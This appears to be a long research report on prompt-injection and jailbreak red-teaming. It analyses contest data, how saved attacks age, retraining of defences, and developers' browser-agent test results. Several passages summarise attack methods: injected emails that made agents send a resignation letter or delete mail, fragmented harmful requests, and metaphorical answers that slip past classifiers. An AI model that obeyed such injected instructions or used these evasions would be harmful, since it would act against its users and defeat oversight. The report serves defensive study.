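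Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran their detectors on the saved attacks from both phases that had triggered the assistant's email tool. The lowest true positive rate fell from 60% on first-phase attacks to 43% on second-phase ones, while another rose from 88% to almost 100%. This is one of very few tests of the same detectors on prompt injections from two known periods. It measures more than ordinary drift, though, because second-phase contestants had to write emails that differed from the blocked ones and got past improved defences.

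### Why automation came out ahead on Crucible

The contests so far provide little evidence on whether people should work by hand. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where people try to break language models set up as puzzles. The data cover 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated their attacks had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for those who worked manually.

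These figures are shares of user-challenge pairs, although the paper sometimes describes them as the success rates of attempts. Each pair is one person working on one challenge, and it counts as a success if that person ever solves it. Overall, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. Users made an average of about 32 attempts on each challenge they tried. If each attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, they would solve 47% of those challenges, close to the measured 48.8%. The match is partly luck, because one user alone made 37,698 attempts, but it shows how a rate near 2% and a rate near 50% can describe the same data.

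Only 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5%, involved any automation. In 160 of them, users relied entirely on automation and succeeded 76.9% of the time. In the other 187, they combined automated and manual sessions and succeeded 63.1% of the time. The headline figure includes these mixed pairs as automated. Manual work was much more common, so it still accounted for about nine in ten of the challenges that users solved.

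Self-selection could explain much of the gap. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled, and certainly more committed, than someone who types three messages and leaves. The way sessions were classified may also widen the gap. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so users who gave up quickly were almost always put in the manual group. Users who solved a puzzle on the second message were put there too, which would narrow the gap. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to one method and give both groups the same time.

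These results are consistent with the contest in which a crowd beat Nasr and colleagues' search program, because Crucible's figures include every individual who failed. Together, Crucible's users broke all 30 challenges. They made 55,201 attempts at the hardest one, and about 17 succeeded.

The tasks also differed. Many Crucible puzzles suit systematic search, because they stay the same for months and a program can try small variations until one succeeds. Mulla and colleagues found that manual users were often about five times as fast on certain puzzles that needed creative reasoning. Most of the automation was also the kind an individual user could write in 2024, so the data are not a test of the AI attackers that companies built in 2026.

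### How saved attacks age

Organisers keep successful attacks and use them to test other models. While the attacks are recent, they can reveal weaknesses even in models that were not in the contest. The Agent Red Teaming challenge produced a collection of 4,700 attacks, with up to five for each combination of model and scenario. When Gray Swan tried them on 19 models, a single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

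The Arena's collection gives some evidence of whether attacks keep working on newer models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the original 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap comes from how the team chose the attacks, since 344 of them were included because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 had worked again, the remaining attacks would have worked 37% of the time on that model, still more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

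A saved attack can also fail when the system has not changed, because a language model may respond differently to the same text. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when replayed on the model they had originally broken. Up to half of such replays could therefore fail without any ageing. To measure ageing, a tester has to replay each attack several times on both the old system and the new one.

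After a year or so, the saved attacks may be nearly useless against the strongest models. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, saved human attacks, by then a static test set, almost always failed on recent Gemini models, while new automated attacks still succeeded in many scenarios.

A collection of attacks stays useful for longer if the attacks were found against a strong model, though finding them takes far more attempts. The 44 Arena attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a range of 15% to 50% for transfer between models in the earlier challenge.

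The 44 attacks that broke Opus make up less than 2% of the Arena's collection, because weak models fail more often and so supply more examples. A developer who reports one average over the whole collection is therefore mostly reporting resistance to attacks that worked on weak models. The average for Opus was 2.5%.

Who can access the saved attacks also affects how useful they remain as a test over time. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so that the developer could improve its models. If a developer trains on those attacks, retesting with them may measure memorisation more than resistance. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Keeping the rest private slows both misuse and overfitting, but independent researchers who want to train a detector get only the weakest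 examples.

Attacks from past competitions can help train automated attackers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade writes a new injection for each target, so it can reuse a contestant's technique without the original wording. The report also warns that Shade was trained against Claude models, which makes comparisons between developers' models unreliable.

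### Comparing one round with the next

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and current models. According to Reflection AI, which released its Beam model in November 2026, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Results from these rounds could show whether human attackers are succeeding less often, but Gray Swan does not seem to have published them for each round. Its *Latest News* announces an even larger competition in October 2026 and lists no findings from the earlier ones.

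The October competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes, with sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection AI describes the competition as a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software companies use to run their agents. Fredrikson told Kahn that models on the public platform have guardrails. If those guardrails include detectors, the competition is a better test of real products than the 2025 Arena was, but a lower attack success rate than in 2025 could be due to the detectors, the models or both.

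Even published totals would be hard to compare, as the contests that do have results show.

| Contest | Attempts | Success per attempt | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, spring 2025 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | breaking a rule, by direct or indirect attack |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 271,588 | 3.2% | usually a harmful action that the reply concealed |
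| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 370,724 | 0.8% | sending the right email past the defence |
| LLMail-Inject, second phase | 90,916 | 0.3% | the same, with stronger defences |
| Crucible, 2024 to 2025 | 214,271 | 2.0% | solving the puzzle |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in Gray Swan's two 2025 contests, but the contests differed too much for this to show whether models improved that year. The second used newer models and required attackers to hide what they had done, which would tend to lower the rate. It also allowed only indirect attacks, which had been the more successful kind in the first, and this would tend to raise it. The net effect is unknown. Gray Swan's earliest contest, in autumn 2024, is even less comparable because it tested jailbreaks.

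A contest's overall rate also depends on where contestants choose to spend their effort:

overall success rate = Σ w_i · r_i

where r_i is the success rate for one combination of model and scenario, and w_i is the share of attempts that contestants devote to it. Suppose attacks succeed 8% of the time on one model and 1% of the time on another. If contestants divide their attempts equally, the overall rate is 4.5%. If they make 80% of their attempts on the stronger model in the next round, perhaps because the prize is larger, the rate drops to 2.4% although neither model has changed.

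Comparisons between models within one round are more reliable. In the Arena, the organisers hid the models' names, gave each contestant a different set of false ones and made the default model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' ranking changed little during the contest. A model that joins late can still look worse than it is, because contestants arrive with attacks they have already perfected. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives this as a possible reason for the high success rate against OpenAI's o3. Organisers could make rounds easier to compare by keeping a few old models and scenarios in every contest, although contestants would already have practised on them.

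### Prizes, instructions and missing attackers

The way organisers reward contestants influences which attacks they try. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, $86,000, half of the prize money, went to leaderboards for the total number of successful attacks, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*. This favoured variations of attacks that already worked. LLMail-Inject gave more points for levels that few teams had solved, which encouraged contestants to attack hard defences. If contestants use fewer techniques in one contest than in an earlier one with different prizes, the scoring alone might explain the drop.

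The wording of the instructions may also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, wrote 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises, including the Agent Red Teaming challenge, and gave them to the same automated attacker. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined it. They were also higher with very general or very specific descriptions of the target than with descriptions in between. The attackers were language models trying to produce harmful content, so people writing prompt injections might react differently. Even so, organisers who reword their instructions between rounds cannot assume that the new wording leaves success rates unchanged.

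Contest entrants also don't represent criminals well. One of LLMail-Inject's third-prize winners trains language models at work, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Contestants face no penalty for failed attempts and no risk of arrest, so they can be far more reckless than someone who needs to stay unnoticed. In the Arena, they could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one chance to work.

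Criminals have some advantages over contestants. They can choose a company with weak defences, spend months on it and combine an injection with a stolen password or a phone call. They can also send a series of messages that build on one another, which the Arena did not allow. Someone who could sell a technique to criminals for more than the prize money also has good reason to keep it out of the contest, so the most valuable attacks may never appear in these records.

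## Experiments on retraining defences with the attacks that testers find

Retraining a defence on the attacks from a contest should stop those attacks and may stop rewordings of them, but it is much more useful if it also stops attacks that no tester has reported yet. Most research on this uses jailbreaks or attacks written by programs. There is much less evidence about prompt injection detectors retrained on attacks that people found.

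### Learning from a single example

An early experiment suggested that a developer might need very few reports. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the defender as few as one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful prompts, on these variations and on ordinary chatbot conversations.

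With one example of each kind of attack, the share of new attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three protected models. It fell by a factor of more than 15 when the attacks used altered versions of the same methods. Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variations.

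These tests used variations on techniques already in the training data, such as Morse code where the training attacks used simple ciphers, so they can't show whether the classifier would stop a new technique. They may also understate false alarms, because Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary conversations, which probably contain very little harmless text in cipher. When Akhi added 24 attacks to a detector's training data, the detector began flagging most harmless encoded prompts.

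Later work supports the method for familiar techniques. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak classifiers generally caught more attacks when their training data included more kinds of automatic alteration, such as translation and paraphrase. But even with weekly self-labelling, Piet and colleagues' detector missed most attacks from two programs whose output was not in its training data.

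### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

A large collection of attacks can still be a poor training set. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared PISmith, the automated attacker built by Yin and colleagues, with RL-Hammer, which also learns by reinforcement learning. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks for an AI agent. PISmith succeeded at least once in 385 tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 187 tasks and collected 4,282.

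The team then retrained the model on each collection in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model practised on tasks that contained an injection and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to copy actions recorded when no injection was present. The team repeated the whole procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, and with attacks collected by its own automated attacker, PIPETTE.

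For the test, He and colleagues used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three attack methods absent from training. One was a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two were search programs with about 250 tries per task, one of them a version of the program that Nasr and colleagues used. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked.

| Model and type of retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
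|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection of attacks was larger than RL-Hammer's for both models, but retraining on it gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The difference is large only in the first row (19 against 11), and the other rows differ by one or two tasks. Even the first-row difference is not conclusive, because one at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if both versions were equally easy to hijack and the tasks were independent.

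The retrained models also differed in how well they did ordinary tasks. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53 of 97 and the one trained on PISmith's completed 59, compared with 60 for the original model. The smaller collection's advantage may therefore come partly from producing an agent that carried out fewer instructions of any kind, including attackers' instructions.

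The 40 tasks were unusually vulnerable because the team chose ones in which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen model. The results therefore do not show how often attacks would succeed across all tasks. They are better suited to comparing defences, because every version faced the same tasks.

PIPETTE's results are stronger evidence that the content of a collection matters. In the first row, its version completed 58 ordinary tasks, about as many as PISmith's, but attackers hijacked it in only 8 tasks, compared with 19 for PISmith's. PIPETTE also gave the best defence in every other row. Its collection for Qwen was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

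### Rewarding new techniques

He et al. think that PISmith and RL-Hammer collected many rewordings of a few techniques. Rewarding an automated attacker for every success encourages it to repeat whatever works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs include measures to promote variety, but these are based on wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks might learn to resist one trick in thousands of forms but remain vulnerable to others.

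PIPETTE instead tries to measure variety in technique. A small language model describes each trick in a successful attack, leaving out details such as account numbers. The program converts the descriptions into embeddings and reduces them to 32 basic techniques by choosing D and G to minimise

½ ‖X − DG‖² + λ · Σ |G_ij|

Here X contains the embeddings of the descriptions, D contains the 32 techniques, and G gives the amount of each technique needed to reconstruct each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second, weighted by λ, favours reconstructions that use only a few techniques.

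When a new attack arrives, the program finds the combination of known techniques that comes closest to it. A larger language model then rates how completely those techniques explain the attack. The attacker's bonus is

bonus = s · (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful rewording of a known trick has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra, while a successful new trick earns a bonus near 1. The program updates its techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to a trick it has abandoned.

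To check their explanation, the team measured how well the techniques in each collection accounted for the chat-formatting attacks used in the test. For Qwen, the average rating levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer's collection but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE's. The rating for PISmith's collection stopped improving after about 50 of 250 training steps.

This fits the explanation, but the ratings come from a language model, and nobody has compared them with human judgements. PIPETTE was also trained to score well on the same kind of rating. It trained on 12 tasks per step, compared with four for the other two, so its attacks may cover a wider range of situations as well as more techniques. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a lack of variety is the only cause.

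Their complete defence also teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. After this training, the two search programs hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks on three models. On one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger program had hijacked 37 before retraining. Retraining did not much reduce performance on ordinary tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97, three more than the original. However, the model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and the team did one round of attack and repair. A second round might have found weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

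These experiments retrained an agent, which can ignore an injection and still use the rest of an email, unlike a detector that removes the whole email. In the same paper's tests with fixed attacks, Qwen3-4B finished an average of 44.5% of users' tasks without a defence, 25.5% when Meta's Prompt Guard filtered its input, and 57.9% after PIPETTE's training. Retraining on varied attacks may well help detectors too, but the study did not test this.

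The team also did not use human attackers, who could cause the same problem, especially in contests that pay by the number of successful attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's red-teaming for Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, but the company has not published how many techniques the testing covers.

### Jailbreak detectors revised after long human testing

The closest published case of a developer revising detectors after extensive human testing is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The classifiers are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in an area such as chemical weapons. In the first design, one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the model's answer as the model produced it. Language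 models generated much of the training data from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype for two months, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a lower estimate of about 3,200. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted described a way to get the prototype to answer all ten test questions, even when an answer needed only half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable.

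The team then expanded the rules on harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models. A revised version for chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. The paper's human testers had attacked only the prototype, so their thousands of hours of testing are weak evidence about the version that people could use.

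Anthropic also opened a public demo, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels, and one found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack found in further testing. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in metaphors or use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looks harmless by itself.

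The team responded by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt. They used the existing type of prompt classifier, without special training. The fix therefore came from giving the classifier information it had lacked, which more examples of the same attacks could not have supplied. Injection detectors that do not see the user's request also lack relevant information.

Reading both texts raised compute use by half, so the team next added a smaller classifier that passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first check and also contributes to the second. In the table, a break counts as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The compute figures are relative to the first system.

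| System | Attempts by testers | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

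The reduction in cost is clear, but the last system's record of a single break in about 1,736 hours of testing is less informative than it looks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious breaks. If breaks occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

so luck could explain the result. The three later systems together provide better evidence, with 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. Even this comparison is imperfect because the team changed the questions and the prizes along the way, and the systems protected different models.

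Some attackers outside the bounty programme were stronger than its paid testers. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The published tests of the final system, from January 2026, found no universal jailbreaks.

The team also tested several classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges, all from testers whose attacks were not used in training, so that a classifier could not score well by recognising one person's style. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe. But the team did not compare these classifiers with otherwise identical ones trained without any testers' attacks, so the result cannot show how much training on those attacks helped.

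Jailbreaks of this kind are probably easier to detect than prompt injections, because a classifier can check an answer for dangerous chemistry regardless of the trick that produced it.

### From one phase of a contest to the next

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest allows a more direct test because its two phases took place months apart. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained simple classifiers on emails from the first phase and tested them on emails from the second. The classifiers used the words and word pairs in an email to predict how far the attack would get, for example whether it would evade the contest's defences or make the assistant use its email tool.

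The next table shows their F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth column uses the threshold that worked best on the second phase, which a developer could not have known in advance. The last column gives the score for predicting that every second-phase email would succeed. If a share p of attacks succeed at a step, that score is 2p / (1 + p).

| Prediction | Random split | Second phase | Second phase, best threshold | Predicting success every time |
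|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades the defences | 0.821 | 0.457 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Triggers the email tool | 0.527 | 0.077 | 0.137 | 0.119 |

The classifiers used patterns in first-phase emails to predict which second-phase emails would work. Even with the best threshold, they did little or no better than a rule that ignores the email.

The classifiers did poorly, but changes in the attacks explain only part of this. Microsoft had also strengthened the defences, so an email that evaded them in January might have failed in March. No classifier could have learned that from first-phase data. Also, nearly all the emails were attacks, so the classifiers had to predict which attacks would succeed, which is a different task from separating attacks from ordinary mail.

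Hashmi and colleagues also trained a detector to separate LLMail-Inject attacks from harmless text and tested it on BIPIA, a separate collection of indirect injections. Its AUC was 0.572, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, while a detector trained on BIPIA itself reached 0.904. LLMail-Inject contained very few harmless emails, which probably contributed to the poor result. Fomin tested a probe on LLMail-Inject after it had been trained on other datasets, including attacks from two password-guessing games. The probe labelled 71% of LLMail-Inject texts correctly when it used activations from the end of the user's message, but 29% when it used those just before the model's reply.

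Hashmi and colleagues' detector also raised many false alarms. After training on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA together, it flagged 65.2% of harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. Adding other harmless prompts of this type to the training data reduced the figure to 0.6%, while the F1 score on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730.

None of these experiments retrains an injection detector on attacks that human testers found and then compares the old and new versions on attacks that people developed later. No published study seems to have done this. Microsoft came close when it updated Prompt Shield between the two phases, but it changed the other defences at the same time.

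One of those changes was a blocklist built from first-phase attacks. For each sentence on the list, Abdelnabi and colleagues generated paraphrases and used them to set how similar a new sentence had to be for the system to block it. The blocklist can stop rewordings of those attacks, but an attacker may still use the same technique in a new message.

The team later showed that a program can do this easily. They had a language model sort successful second-phase attacks into 12 families of techniques, then used descriptions of those families to generate 500 new attacks. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, two models released after the contest.

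## What developers report from deployed agents

Companies that run AI agents for the public can test the whole product, including safeguards outsiders cannot inspect, and look for real attacks in their traffic. They also decide which results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they test and repair their browser agents, which open pages, click and type on a user's behalf. Anthropic has published attack success rates since August 2025, but it has changed its tests so often that only a few figures are comparable.

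### OpenAI's repair cycle for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write injections that make the agent carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or moving money.

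The attacker can test drafts before it settles on an attack. It sends a draft to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times. It gets much more feedback than Nasr and colleagues' search program did. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this access will help it find attacks before they do.

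In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker emailed a user instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users. Engineers also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same cycle.

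OpenAI reports that the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It did not publish how many strategies the attacker and the human testers each found, how many both found, or how much effort each method took. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much the company still depends on people. It would depend mostly on them if they had found 50 strategies and the program had added one, but not if the program had added another 50.

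OpenAI also did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, or how long it took to release the repair after finding the attacks. The account is good evidence that a company can run the whole cycle on a public product, but weak evidence of how much safer the product became.

People and programs may each find attacks that the other misses, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with Anthropic's view, a month earlier, that people were better at finding creative attacks. OpenAI later compared its automated attacker with people, but the comparison does not settle the matter because it measured how often attacks worked, not how many different strategies each side discovered.

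### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic began piloting its agent, Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 users in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports tests in which the agent had permission to act without asking. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called the lower rate catastrophic and doubted that anyone could build such an agent safely.

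The table also shows Anthropic's later results. The May 2026 figures come from its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Date | Model | Attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | not named | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | automated attacker, 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% | 1.4% |
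| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | professional red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 with auto mode | as in May | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 with auto mode | as in May | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 with auto mode | red-teamers' attacks developed against Opus 4.7, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.1% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 with auto mode | as in the row above | 2.6% | 0% |

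Auto mode uses probes to warn the model about likely injections. It also uses a separate classifier, which compares each of the agent's planned actions with the user's request and blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the one announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the last row does not describe its current best model.

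From November 2025 on, the rates are shares of attempts. It is less clear what the August rates are shares of. Twenty-nine successes in 123 cases would give 23.6%, but no whole number of successes in 123 gives 11.2%, so the team may have run some cases more than once.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes the agents look less secure. Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios (63%) for Opus 4.8 and in 11 (8.5%) for Opus 5. In those 11, attacks worked more than 40% of the time, so an attacker who found one of them would not have needed many attempts.

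### What a rate of zero can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the July result, and noted that the zero applies only with auto mode on. Even with auto mode, a finite test can't rule out a small failure rate. If no attack succeeds in n independent scenarios, the highest rate of vulnerable scenarios that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

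1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 scenarios, this limit is 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give 0.23%, but ten attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so the higher figure is safer. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The attacker's knowledge matters more than this statistical uncertainty. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in its July system card. In September, however, the company explained that its red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. The attacks were therefore a static test set for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with auto mode. A red-teamer with a month to work against auto mode might have found a weakness that these attacks did not expose.

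Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* puts the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 at under 0.08%, a figure that probably comes from one success in 1,290 attempts. It also warns that new attacks may emerge that Anthropic's tests did not cover.

### Why the browser figures do not form a trend

In the table, the success rate of attacks on Claude without safeguards rose from 8.0% in November to 31.5% in May. Both the model and the attacks changed in that time, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became much easier to attack. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a later test of Opus 4.5 in which stronger attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded 17.6% of the time, more than twice as often as in November.

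Anthropic has also changed how it counts attempts. The November test excluded attempts in which the agent finished its task without opening the page that carried the injection. For the tests with 129 and 110 scenarios, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack. Suppose 400 of 1,000 attacks reach an agent and 40 succeed. The success rate is 10% among attacks that reach the agent but 4% among all attacks. A model that opens more pages could have a higher overall rate without being more susceptible to the attacks it encounters.

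The November test also ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, while the later figures in the table come from models with thinking on. Thinking can make a large difference. On the same 129 scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without it. Anthropic also replaced the model that judged whether attacks had succeeded, and the new judging process produces fewer false positives.

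Anthropic retired the older test because none of its attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without probes or classifiers. On the newer attacks, Opus 5 without safeguards still failed 3.8% of the time. A company that kept only the older test could have reported perfect results and missed this weakness.

Comparisons within a single round of testing are much more informative than comparisons between rounds. In July, Anthropic gave several models the same 129 scenarios, so most of the fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5 probably reflects a real difference between the models. Opus 5's rate was 2.1% in September, but the test had changed by then.

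### Separating the safeguards from the model

A simple measure of what safeguards add is the share of otherwise successful attacks that they prevent:

reduction = 1 − (success rate with safeguards / success rate without them)

In July, the safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by 99.7%. Upgrading to Opus 5 without any safeguards would have prevented 88% of those attacks. Many attacks would have failed after either change, so it makes little sense to divide credit for the improvement between the safeguards and the model.

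How much auto mode helps also depends on the model. Claude Mythos 5 was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, at 29.7%, and auto mode reduced that to zero. Sonnet 5 was already at 0.93% without safeguards, so auto mode could reduce it only slightly.

In November 2025, Anthropic used the same measure to test four models without safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with a new set that included better classifiers. It later used that measure to test the November safeguards against the stronger attacks.

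| Safeguards | Reduction on the test of the time | Reduction on the next test |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 53% | 5% to 22%, depending on the model |
| November 2025 | 80% to 86%, depending on the model | 5% (Opus 4.5 only) |

Twice, safeguards that had stopped at least half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded did much worse on the next test. This is probably the best evidence from a developer that a detector that isn't updated can quickly become less protective as attacks improve, but it doesn't measure how quickly this happens in real use. The later attacks may have differed in kind as well as strength, and the red-teamers may have kept certain attacks because those attacks got past the safeguards in place at the time. The August safeguards also included changes to the model's instructions and a list of blocked sites, so the August row doesn't show the effect of a detector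 alone.

The browser results for auto mode do not show how much the probes contribute, because the action classifier was always on too and can catch attacks that the probes miss.

### The same probes against a stronger attacker

Anthropic's coding tests isolate the effect of the probes. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes. For its September system card, Anthropic used two versions of Shade, and Gray Swan had trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows success rates per attempt for models with thinking turned on.

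| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 failed in about one attempt in 37 in the older test and in nine out of ten against a stronger attacker, although the model and the scenarios were the same. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, because the attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it is tested on and gets many attempts. Real attackers rarely know the target so well. Still, the result shows that a low failure rate against one attacker can give customers little warning of how the model will perform against another.

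The probes kept most of their value on Opus 5, where the reduction fell only from 85% to 80%. On Sonnet 5, it fell from 70% to 19%. A probe only warns the model, so the reduction depends on two things:

reduction = d · c

Here d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probe flags, and c is the share of those that fail because of the warning. The probe on Sonnet 5 may have missed most of the new attacks, or the model may have followed the injected instructions despite the warnings. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing how many attacks the probes flagged.

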